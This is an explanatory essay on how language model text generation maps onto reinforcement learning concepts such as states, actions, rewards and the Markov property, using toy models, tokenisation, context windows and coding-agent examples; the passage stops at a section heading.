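# Are language model completions meaningfully treated as states and goals?

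## What are states, actions and goals, and how are they mapped onto text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and the list of possible tokens is finite, usually with 32,000 to 128,000 entries (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). To generate text, a program feeds a prompt into the network, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The program repeats this until it draws a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The generated text is called the completion. The prompt together with the tokens generated so far is called the prefix.

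Researchers who train these models often describe the loop in terms from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour. They call the prefix a state, the next token an action, and the finished text the end of a trajectory or, more loosely, a goal. These terms come from work on robots and board games, where a state is a position and a goal is somewhere to get to. They fit text better in some respects than in others.

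### The model as a distribution over completions

The token-by-token loop rests on an identity from probability theory, the chain rule. The probability of a whole sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each taken given the pieces before it. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the completion (the last one being the stop token) and π for the model. Then:

π(y ∣ x) = π(y₁ ∣ x) × π(y₂ ∣ x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ ∣ x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

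*How Generative Models Generate* (2026) presents this factorisation as the common principle of all autoregressive models, which generate each piece from the pieces already there. The factorisation is exact, so a distribution over single tokens, applied repeatedly, defines a distribution over whole completions.

The probabilities come from training, of which there are two main kinds. In pretraining, the network reads prefixes from real documents, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next, without using the network's own output. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own completions, something scores them (such as a check on a maths answer or a second network trained to predict human preferences), and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the expected score, or reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on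 LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out both objectives. An intermediate stage, supervised fine-tuning, applies the pretraining objective to examples of good responses.

### What a Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. For example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, and its goal is the top right square. The states are the nine squares, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. Here, the robot moves as instructed with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 its wheels slip and it stays put. The reward is a number attached to each step, here −1 for every attempted move until the robot reaches the goal square, where the run ends.

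A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Go up to the top row, then go right" is an example. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that run. The value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards under a given policy. The corner start is four successful moves from the goal, and each success takes 1.25 attempts on average, so under the up-then-right policy the start has a value of −5 and the centre square a value of −2.5. Both squares would have lower values under a policy of moving at random.

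"Markov" means that the distribution over the next state depends only on the current state and action (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). If the robot stands on the centre square and tries to go up, how it reached the centre doesn't affect where it ends up.

An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution over starting states, but no separate component for a goal. People call the top right square the goal because the rewards make it worth reaching quickly. Moving the finishing square to the other corner would change the rewards and where a run ends, but not the robot or its available moves.

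### The standard mapping onto text

The usual way of casting text generation as an MDP goes by the name of the token-level MDP. It matches the parts as follows.

| Part | Robot on the grid | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | The square it stands on | The prefix: sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) |
| Action | Up, down, left or right | The next token: aₜ = yₜ |
| Transition | Moves with probability 0.8, stays put with 0.2 | Appends the token: sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ) |
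| Policy | A direction for each square | The model's next-token distribution: π(yₜ ∣ sₜ) |
| Reward | −1 for each attempted move | R(x, y) at the stop token, 0 at every earlier step |
| End of a run | The goal square | The stop token, or the length limit |

Researchers still state it this way. In a note titled *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (October 2026) start the process at the prompt, append each token to the state and give the whole reward on the stop token. The process then enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which gives no reward. They also explain that the expected sum of the token-level rewards equals the expected score of the whole completion, so the step-by-step version has the same training objective as the version that scores finished texts. The only assumption they need is that generation ends with probability one, which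 a maximum length guarantees.

Text differs from the grid in two ways. First, a token, once drawn, is always added to the end of the text, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness is in the policy and none is in the environment. Second, the final state contains every action that led to it, unlike the robot's goal square, which doesn't show the route the robot took. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the trajectory as alternating states and tokens, and the last state is the prompt followed by the complete response. Reading a finished completion therefore reveals the entire trajectory, which is why "completion" is easily used to name a state, a trajectory or an outcome.

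Some researchers leave the prompt out of the state, some count a whole tool call as one action, and in the bandit view the entire completion is a single action.

### Where the mapping came from

The mapping of states and actions onto text is older than large language models. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) describes a way to predict answers with many interdependent parts, such as a part-of-speech label for every word in a sentence. The state is the input together with the parts predicted so far, and the action is the next part. The paper uses the reinforcement learning term "policy" simply because the same classifier runs many times and its earlier outputs affect its later inputs.

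The idea came to text generation as a way to solve two practical problems. Networks learned from real sentences but then had to continue from their own, so early mistakes accumulated. The scores used to judge translations also applied to whole sentences and gave no gradient to train on. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) addressed both problems by treating the network as an agent, the next word as its action and a translation score as a reward at the end of the sentence. Their state was the network's hidden units, not the text. With about 10,000 words to choose from and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are at least 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, so they began from a network already trained on real sentences instead of a random one.

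Within a year, researchers were treating the text itself as the state. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) described the state as "uniquely defined by the sequence of actions taken so far" and defined the value of an unfinished translation as the score expected if the model continues from there. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used the same states and actions and compared the situation to Go, where the reward also comes only at the end of the game. Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) used "Generation as a Token-Level MDP" as a section heading in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, where they described their software library for training language models with RL. OpenAI's InstructGPT applied RL to language models at scale in the same year, by which time a description first adopted for convenience in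 translation and labelling had become the default account of how assistants learn.

### A toy model

Real prefix trees are too big to draw, so this example uses a very small model. It has two ordinary tokens, a and b, plus the stop token. At each step, the probabilities are 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for stop, except that the model always stops after two ordinary tokens. The prompt never changes, so it can be left out of the notation. There are seven possible completions.

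| Completion | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| a | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| aa | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.15 |
| ba | 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.15 |
| bb | 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.09 |

The completions' probabilities add up to 1, as they must by the chain rule. Each of the seven completions has a corresponding prefix, and the two are easy to confuse. The model reaches the prefix a with probability 0.5, because half of all runs begin with a. It produces the completion a with probability only 0.10, because most of those runs continue to a second token.

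We can now add a terminal reward, which is 1 if the completion contains a b and 0 if it doesn't. The prefix b has value 1 because it already contains a b. The prefix a has value 0.3, the chance that the next token is b. The empty prefix has value 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.45, which matches the sum of the probabilities of b, ab, ba and bb in the table. So an unfinished text can have a definite value even though the scorer evaluates only finished ones.

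The toy example also shows how differently pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) treat the same tree. Suppose a collection of 100 texts contains the seven completions in exactly the proportions above. Fifty texts begin with a, thirty begin with b and twenty stop at once, and the second step has the same ratio after either a or b. The optimum for pretraining on this collection is to give a, b and stopping probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at both steps. RL with only the reward for b would end at a policy that never produces the empty text, a or aa, however common those are in the collection. In practice, RL usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model before RL, so the result lies somewhere between the reference model and that policy.

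Training changes only the probability of each action in each state, and leaves the states, actions and transitions the same. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as imitation on an MDP with the reward function removed. A model that has only been pretrained already has states and actions in the formal sense, but in that description it has no reward, so nothing could serve as the goal square.

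### Three questions to keep apart

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the mapping "exact at the level of autoregressive token generation", because appending a token is deterministic. This is a claim about formal correctness, so one can settle it by checking the definitions. Whether it holds depends on the choice of state. The last token alone, for example, would leave out history that the model uses.

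The mapping can be correct without being useful. A program that prints the digits of pi fits the same scheme, with the digits so far as the state and the next digit as the action, but describing it this way teaches nobody anything about pi. For language models, the mapping's usefulness depends on what the step-by-step description lets people do, above all in training. Standard training methods apply that description only in part. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) remarks on the oddity that they score the completion as one unit and then optimise it token by token.

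Mapping text generation onto states, actions and rewards does not by itself show that a model wants anything, but the literature often describes models as having goals with little comment. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines its reward carefully, then says that the trained model generates tokens "with the goal of maximizing the long-term sequence reward". The researchers chose that reward and used it in the training algorithm. The further claim that the trained network has adopted it as its own goal needs separate evidence.

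The formalism can't provide that evidence. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function in the token-level MDP, under an objective that also includes a bonus for randomness in the policy. For the toy, one such function gives each token a reward equal to the logarithm of its existing probability. With the bonus included, the best possible policy then has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same method would work for any other three probabilities, so the existence of such a reward is no reason to think that the toy, or any larger model, wants anything.

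## Which piece of text is the state, and does it satisfy the Markov assumption?

When people describe text generation as a sequence of states, some take the state to be the latest token, some take it to be all the text so far, and some take it to be the part of the text that still fits in the model's input. The choice matters because the Markov property requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects what comes next. A poorly chosen state can fail this requirement even when the process itself is simple.

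### The last token

In early 2023, Jan K and other researchers posted a proposal for a "semiotic physics" on the AI Alignment Forum. They wanted to study a language model as physicists study a law of nature, treating the texts it generates as the things that move under that law. They borrowed their definitions from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time by a fixed rule. They define a single token as a state and a sequence of tokens as a trajectory. A transition rule turns the trajectory so far into a probability for each possible next token.

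They did not keep to these definitions. In one footnote, they call the transition rule Markovian by definition, although the rule takes a whole trajectory as input and a state is only one token. In another, they estimate the number of possible states from the vocabulary size and maximum input length of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which amounts to counting whole sequences.

Their opening experiment is also evidence against treating a single token as the state. They had OpenAI's ada model generate coin flips by setting the probability of every token except 0 and 1 to zero. Once the model had written the same token four or five times in a row, it gave that token a high probability of coming next. The chance of another 0 therefore depends on how many 0s in a row came before it, which the latest token alone doesn't show.

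A reader objected in the comments that the whole sequence should be the state, so that a trajectory would be a list of sequences, each one token longer than the last. According to a follow-up comment, the token could still be called the state, but then the transition probability would be non-Markovian and "all the math gets really hard". Jan K answered that the math is cleaner with tokens as states, and that this also fits a geometric intuition. If a system's motion depends only on its present position x, then the state is x, not the list of past positions. In Jan K's view, the state is still x in a higher-order system, but the motion also depends on the direction from which the system came. Jan K offered to concede if someone gave a compelling argument against this.

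A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, so its position alone doesn't determine where it will be next. Physicists therefore include velocity in the state. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, notes that one can predict classical physics from positions and velocities at a single moment, or equivalently from positions at two consecutive moments. Kaelbling's *Finite-history-window Approach* describes a similar remedy in reinforcement learning, which restores the Markov property by letting decisions depend on a window of recent observations, as Lin and Mitchell did for balancing a pole.

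If a language model reads up to K tokens, its state must contain the last K tokens, or the whole text if it is shorter, so one extra token is not enough. This is the sequence the objector had in mind. The blog post *Transformers as Markov processes* describes generation as an ordinary Markov process when states are strings, and as a process of order K, in which the next token depends on the previous K, when states are single tokens. Both conventions describe the same model. But the standard results about MDPs, including the idea that a state has a value, assume the ordinary Markov property, so they apply only when states are strings.

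The toy model from the previous section shows the failure in numbers. After the prefix b, it stops with probability 0.2. After the prefix ab, it stops with probability 1. Both prefixes end in b, so someone who sees only the last token has to average. Runs reach the prefix b with probability 0.3, ab with 0.15 and bb with 0.09, which gives a stopping probability of

(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.54 ≈ 0.56

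That figure is wrong for all three prefixes. Knowing what came before the b would correct it, but under the Markov property, knowing the past should never help.

### Dynamics, reward and policy

The semiotic physics post has no actions, but an MDP does, which complicates that demonstration. If the state is the last token and the action is the next token, then the next state is the action, whatever came earlier, so the transitions pass the previous section's test for an MDP. The problem is that the toy's choice of next token depends on more than the last one. "Markov" can describe three separate things here, and writers often confuse them.

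Dynamics are Markov if the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward is Markov if it, too, depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) defines reward functions as Markov, so they may depend on states and actions but not on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) allows the reward to be any function of the whole sequence of states and actions.

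A process can have Markov dynamics without having a Markov reward. In an example from Hutter, a fair coin comes up 0 or 1 at every step, and the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. If the state is the latest flip, the dynamics are Markov because the flips are independent, but the reward isn't, because it also depends on the flip before. Defining the state as the last two flips makes the reward Markov too.

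The remaining property is whether the policy depends only on the state. Suppose the robot on the three-by-three grid alternates between going up and going right. It has to remember its last move, because the square it stands on doesn't show that. This doesn't change whether the grid is Markov. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* recalls that when the dynamics and the reward are both Markov, at least one best policy depends only on the current state, but an actual robot or network may not follow such a policy.

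If the dynamics are Markov and the policy depends only on the state, then the states form a Markov chain, a process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one without reference to actions. The semiotic physics footnote asserted this. When the state is the last token, the toy example's dynamics are Markov in the trivial sense, but its states do not form a Markov chain. Its reward is not Markov either, because when the model stops after an "a", the score for containing a "b" is 1 if the text is "ba" and 0 if it is "aa".

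### The prefix

The prefix has all three properties. With sₜ as the prefix and aₜ as the next token, as before, the transition rule is:

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ ∣ s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = 1 if s′ is sₜ with aₜ appended, and 0 otherwise

The next state depends only on sₜ and aₜ, so the dynamics are Markov. The policy also depends only on the state, because the prefix is the network's input, so the successive prefixes form a Markov chain. A terminal reward R(x, y) is Markov because the last state contains both the prompt x and the completion y. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, also conclude that this process satisfies the Markov property, and add that its state grows without limit.

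Putting the whole past into the state blurs the distinction between a state and a trajectory. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) defines the standard token-level MDP and describes each of its states as a trajectory. In semiotic physics, the same object is also called a trajectory, but a trajectory is distinct from a state.

The proof is also very easy. When someone deals cards from a shuffled pack without putting any back, the last card dealt is not a Markov state, because the chance that the next card is an ace depends on how many aces have already gone. If the state is instead the list of all cards dealt so far, the Markov property holds, because the list already contains the earlier states, so they add no information. The same argument works for the weather or share prices.

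*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives a general condition that shows why the Markov assumption is so easy to satisfy. Let φ be a summary that assigns a state to every possible history. The summarised process is Markov if any two histories with the same state, followed by the same action, give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. In the toy example, with the last token as the summary, aa and ba share a state but earn different rewards on stopping, so the condition fails. If the summary is the whole history, no two histories share a state, so the condition can't fail. In the earlier paper, Hutter called this choice "always sufficient but not very useful", because no state ever occurs twice, which leaves little to learn from.

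Text generation is therefore Markov in the prefix, but we learn almost nothing about language or neural networks from this, because it holds only as a result of including every earlier token in the state. The proof also assumes that the recorded tokens are the whole past. A harder and more informative test is whether anything outside the prefix would improve a prediction of the next token or the score. If two runs can have the same prefix but different probabilities for what follows, the prefix is missing relevant information.

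### Text that outgrows the context window

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window. When a text outgrows the window, the program has to stop or drop something. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, analyse a model that drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, the states are all the sequences of between 1 and K tokens, and their number is:

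T + T² + … + Tᴷ ≈ Tᴷ

They built a miniature version with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained a small GPT-like network on a string of 40 digits that followed a rule based on the sum of the previous three. Then they prompted it with each of the 14 sequences and recorded the 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities.

Nobody could do that for a real model. According to Zekri's slides on *Large Language models as Markov Chains*, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048. Its chain is therefore finite but has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states, almost none of which will ever occur. By comparison, the model saw about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in training.

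The text grows until it fills the window, which then stays full, so the chain never returns to shorter texts. Zekri and colleagues prove that, because the chain is finite, it then settles into a unique long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. How fast it settles depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the next-token probabilities more even as it rises. Their miniature model took about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. The theorem applies to a model that never stops writing, but in ordinary use a completion ends at its stop token, usually while the prompt is still in the window.

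The full prefix is still a Markov state when the context is truncated, because it determines which tokens remain in the window. *Transformers as Markov processes* points out that the model can't distinguish two long strings that are the same after cropping. The window is therefore a smaller state that is sufficient for predicting the next token.

The window may be too small to determine the reward. Suppose a scorer gives 1 if the full text contains a b and 0 otherwise. If the only b has dropped out of the window, the final window can be the same as for a text that scores 0. The dynamics are Markov in the window and the policy reads only the window, but the reward depends on the discarded text.

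Aghajohari and colleagues deliberately truncate the text in their training method, Delethink. The model reasons in chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. Within a chunk, each new token goes on the end as usual. At the end of a chunk, the program deletes everything except the question and the last few thousand tokens, and the model continues from there. The transition rule now has two cases, but it is still deterministic. The state is the text that remains in the window, so the model has to write anything it will need later into the part that is kept.

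### One string, two token sequences

A prefix is a sequence of tokens, and different sequences can print as the same text. For example, we can add a third ordinary token to the toy model, one that prints as "ab", and still require the model to stop after two ordinary tokens. If the text so far is "ab", the model may have written the single token "ab" and can continue, or it may have written "a" and then "b" and must stop. The text alone doesn't determine whether the model can continue, so it is not a sufficient state.

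Real vocabularies contain many such overlaps. A model's vocabulary might allow "cat" to be written as one token, as "c" followed by "at", or as three letters, and the number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length. The program that prepares text for a model always picks one of them, the canonical tokenisation, and models normally train on nothing else. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same questions from 20 benchmarks with the text split into different tokens, and measured how much of its usual performance each model kept.

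| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The effect is sometimes beneficial. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of large numbers in threes from the right instead of from the left, the Llama model's accuracy on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Models that had only been pretrained did far worse than the ones in the table. Given text split into single characters, they produced garbled text full of doubled letters, apparently because they treated the unusual tokens as misspellings and continued in the same style. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also holds the string fixed and finds that sensitivity to tokenization differs between languages.

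Those experiments imposed unusual tokens from outside, but models can also produce them unprompted. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that a standard model gives every token sequence some probability, canonical or not. The exact probability of a string is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that print as that string, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) sets out formally. In practice, the canonical sequence accounts for nearly all of that sum. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated the full sum by sampling in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023). In most cases, the resulting log-likelihood differed by no more than 0.5% from that of the canonical sequence alone, though the gap was larger for texts with long, complex words.

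So the visible string is usually a good approximation to the state. But if a program saves a conversation as plain text and later tokenises it again, the model may receive a different state even though the visible text hasn't changed.

### Cached activations and other vectors

The KV cache is a more obvious candidate for a hidden variable. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that computes vectors called keys and values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. Programs store these vectors in the KV cache to avoid computing them again at every step, so something other than the text persists from one token to the next. It could well contain things the text doesn't state, such as a half-finished calculation or a rhyme for the end of the line.

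Even so, leaving the cache out of the state doesn't violate the Markov property. The network's parameters don't change during generation, so the prefix determines the cache completely. A program could delete the cache, run the prefix through the network again and get the same vectors back, apart from rounding errors. Looking inside the cache therefore can't improve a prediction that already uses the prefix and the network, though it might make the prediction much easier to compute.

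A commenter on Jan K's post describes someone who tells a story about a princess and never mentions the colour of her dress, though the storyteller imagines it as blue. The commenter concludes that the text is at best a "rendering of a state". This seems right for human storytellers, since two of them could say exactly the same words with different colours in mind. Two runs of a standard language model with the same text so far can't differ in this way. If the activations already make blue more likely, they do so equally in every run with that prefix. If they leave the colour open, sampling a token settles it, and from then on the colour is in the text. According to a footnote in the post, details that would be fixed in advance in real life, such as a character's intentions, are often determined only as the story is generated.

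The argument about the cache assumes that the cache matches what the network would compute from the current text alone. When Delethink deletes text at the end of a chunk, the remaining tokens have keys and values that the network computed while the deleted text was still visible, so those vectors depend on it. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore clear the cache at that point and process the remaining tokens again, which takes some extra computation. If a program cut the text but kept the old vectors, the text in the window would no longer determine what happens next, although the complete record of tokens, including the deleted ones, still would.

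Similar reasoning covers models that pass a continuous vector from one step to the next in place of a token. Continuity makes no difference. The recurrent networks that Ranzato and colleagues trained in 2015 also carried a vector forward, and the words so far determined it. But suppose a model draws a random vector, keeps it and writes nothing down. Asked to think of a number from one to ten, it could actually have chosen seven before saying so, and another run with the same visible text could have chosen three. The prefix would then fail the harder test, and the state would have to be the prefix together with the vector. The same is true of a vector left over from an earlier conversation whose text no longer exists.

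### Scores that depend on things outside the text

A reward can depend on something that isn't in the text even when the next token doesn't. The score for a maths answer, however, is a function of the prompt and the completion. The scorer uses an answer key that the model never sees, but the problem itself determines the right answer.

When people judge completions, the reward can depend on who is asking. Suppose half of the toy's users want a text with a b in it, the other half want a text without one, and the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of user is asking. The same completion then scores 1 with one kind of user and 0 with the other. If we write u for the user, the reward is R(x, y, u), and the prefix doesn't contain u.

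For a single completion there is a standard way out, which is to replace the reward with its average over users:

R̄(x, y) = E[R(x, y, u) ∣ x, y]

The reward averaged over users depends only on the text, so it is a Markov reward. Training maximises an expected score, so replacing each user's reward with the average leaves the objective unchanged, as long as the completion doesn't influence who the user is. But the average can hide users' preferences. In the toy example, all seven completions have an average reward of 0.5, so every policy does equally well, even though each user has a clear preference.

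Averaging is no longer enough once the user replies. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) define the multi-turn MDP so that the user's next message joins the state after the model's response. The content of that message depends on the user, so the environment is now a source of randomness, unlike in a single completion. A good response may be one that helps the model find out what the user wants.

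### A coding agent with tools

The text differs most from the situation when a model can act on something other than text. A coding agent, for example, is a language model connected to a program that runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the prefix. The model might write a command to open a file, read the contents in its next input, write an edit and then run the tests. The files exist outside the text, and they can change without any new token appearing.

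Researchers model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) defines one for an agent that repairs software.

| Part of the POMDP | In the coding task |
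|---|---|
| Hidden state, z | The whole software environment, including files, source code and running processes |
| Action, a | A command, which the model writes token by token |
| Transition, T(z′ ∣ z, a) | How the environment changes when the command runs |
| Observation, o | The command's output, error messages and exit code; at the start, a description of the problem |
| Observation rule, O(o ∣ z′) | The probability of each output, given the new state |
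| Reward, R(z, a) | 1 at the end if the repaired code passes the tests, otherwise 0 |
| Discount, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards |

The agent can't read z, so it chooses its next command from the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), a record of what it saw and did. This history takes the place of the prefix. Golubev and colleagues call the token-level MDP of a single answer a "degenerate case" of this arrangement, in which the environment provides no feedback.

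The prefix can leave out changes to the environment. Suppose an agent opens a configuration file and reads that a server uses port 8080. Before each later step, a colleague changes the port to 9090 with probability 0.1, and nobody changes it back. Two steps later, the prefix still contains 8080, but the probability that the file does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent now runs a test that always fails if the port has changed, and fails 5% of the time even if it hasn't.

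Someone who could see the file would put the chance of failure at either 0.05 or 1. Someone who has only the prefix has to say 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 1 ≈ 0.23. Two runs can have the same prefix, different files and very different prospects, so the prefix fails the harder test. It still passes the cheap one. The figure of 0.23 follows from the history and nothing else, and in general:

P(o′ ∣ h, a) = Σ P(z ∣ h) × T(z′ ∣ z, a) × O(o′ ∣ z′), summed over all z and z′

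One can therefore treat the histories as the states of an MDP. Its transitions are random and depend on an environment whose workings the agent may not know.

The belief, P(z ∣ h), is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed. If the test in the example fails, the probability that the port is unchanged becomes 0.81 × 0.05 / 0.23, or about 0.18, by Bayes' rule. The belief is also a Markov state, as Hutter notes, and it can be much more compact than the history. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the best action depends on the whole history or, equivalently, on the belief. It adds that finding the exact belief takes too much computation in practice, so trained agents rely on a learned summary of the history. "Belief" here is a technical term for a calculated probability, and a network that reads the prefix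 may or may not compute anything close to it.

How much the prefix leaves out depends on the environment. Golubev and colleagues trained agents in isolated copies of software projects, each started from a stored snapshot, and removed any task whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs. If the agent's commands are as predictable as the remaining tests, the task and the commands so far determine the contents of every file, including those the agent has never opened. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) considers an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the hidden state may include millions of files and documents, service settings and system logs. Other people also work in a live workspace of that kind, so the agent's commands would not be enough to determine what the files contain.

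The literature uses "state" for both sides of this divide. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes another software agent, counts the current file contents as part of the environment state and has the policy read the interaction history. Yuan and Xie consider the right state in a debugging task to be a snapshot of the code together with the relevant logs. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) gives the environment a state z and calls the history the agent's "internal state", although all of that history is visible in the transcript.

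The reward in these tasks depends on z. An agent's last action is typically a command to submit its work. If other people can edit the workspace, two runs may end with the same transcript even though the code passes the tests in one and fails them in the other.

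## What is lost when the state is the whole history?

On the three-by-three grid, the robot can reach the centre by going up and then right, or right and then up. Both routes end on the same square, so what the robot learns there by one route also helps when it takes the other. Much of the efficiency of ordinary reinforcement learning comes from this sharing. Together, the shortest routes between opposite corners of the grid cover nine squares but contain 19 different sequences of moves, counting unfinished ones. On a grid the size of a chessboard, the figures are 64 squares and 12,869 sequences.

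Each prefix contains its whole history. This easily makes prefixes Markov, but it also means that two runs that differ by one token can never reach the same state afterwards. A learner with a separate table entry for every prefix therefore couldn't use anything it had learned about "What is 17 × 23?" when a user typed "What's 17 × 23?"

### Prefixes with the same future

Many differences between prefixes have no effect on what comes next. Two prefixes are equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after one as after the other. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) summarizes the method as "group pasts that lead to the same distribution of futures". Researchers call these groups causal states.

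The paper *Computational Mechanics* builds the groups in stages. It first groups histories by the probabilities they give for the next observation, then splits those groups by the probabilities for the next two, then the next three, and so on.

In the toy model, the first stage groups the empty prefix with a and b, because all three have the same next-token probabilities, and puts aa, ab, ba and bb in a second group, because the model always stops after them. The next stage separates the empty prefix from a and b, because only the empty prefix can still be followed by two ordinary tokens. Later stages change nothing, so the seven prefixes form three causal states, which differ only in whether the model can still write at most two ordinary tokens, one or none.

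### The state depends on the purpose

Suppose a scorer gives 1 to the completion bb and 0 to everything else. The model has a 0.3 chance of scoring 1 from the prefix b and no chance from the prefix a. Keeping the two prefixes merged would give both a value of about 0.11, the average weighted by how often each occurs, which is wrong for both.

Accounting for the reward as well requires a stricter kind of grouping, called a bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar when every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities (*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, 2026). With the reward for bb, the toy has five such groups. A looser method, which *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts with bisimulation, requires only that the values match. On the toy, the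 two methods produce different groups.

| What the state must preserve | Groups of prefixes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | Each prefix alone | 7 |
| The probabilities of what the model writes next | {empty}, {a, b}, {aa, ab, ba, bb} | 3 |
| The effect of each action and the reward for bb | {empty}, {a}, {b}, {aa, ab, ba}, {bb} | 5 |
| The best score still possible after each action | {empty, b}, {a}, {aa, ab, ba}, {bb} | 4 |

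The last row merges the empty prefix with the prefix b. From either prefix, a score of 1 remains possible only if the model writes b next, so "write b" is the right instruction for both. But the merged state isn't Markov, because the next state depends on which prefix the model was at. Writing b leads from the empty prefix back to the merged state, and from b to the finished text bb.

Hutter gives an example of the same kind, in which four observations reduce to two states with correct values although the two-state process isn't Markov. Hutter also proves a general bound for rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If merged histories differ by at most ε in the best achievable value of each action, a policy computed from the merged states falls short of the best one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, while rewards between 0 and 1 can total at most 10. The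 bound becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for an undiscounted task like the toy.

One can merge even more states. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of groupings, from bisimulation, the finest, to one that merges all states with the same best action. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of grouping views of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, ignoring the wallpaper. That grouping would suit a robot that washes dishes, but a robot that decorates would also need information about the wallpaper.

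Records of chess games show the same thing in real text. The openings 1. d4 d5 2. c4 and 1. c4 d5 2. d4 lead to the same position, so they are one state for the purpose of finding the best move. They may be different states for the purpose of predicting a human player's next move, because the order of the moves is a clue to who was playing. A language model in pretraining has to predict the human player's moves. If RL then rewards it for winning, the order of the earlier moves no longer matters.

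Training can also change which prefixes are equivalent. If RL trained the toy model to write b after b but didn't change what it writes after a, the two prefixes would no longer have the same distribution over futures.

### The combination lock and the puzzles

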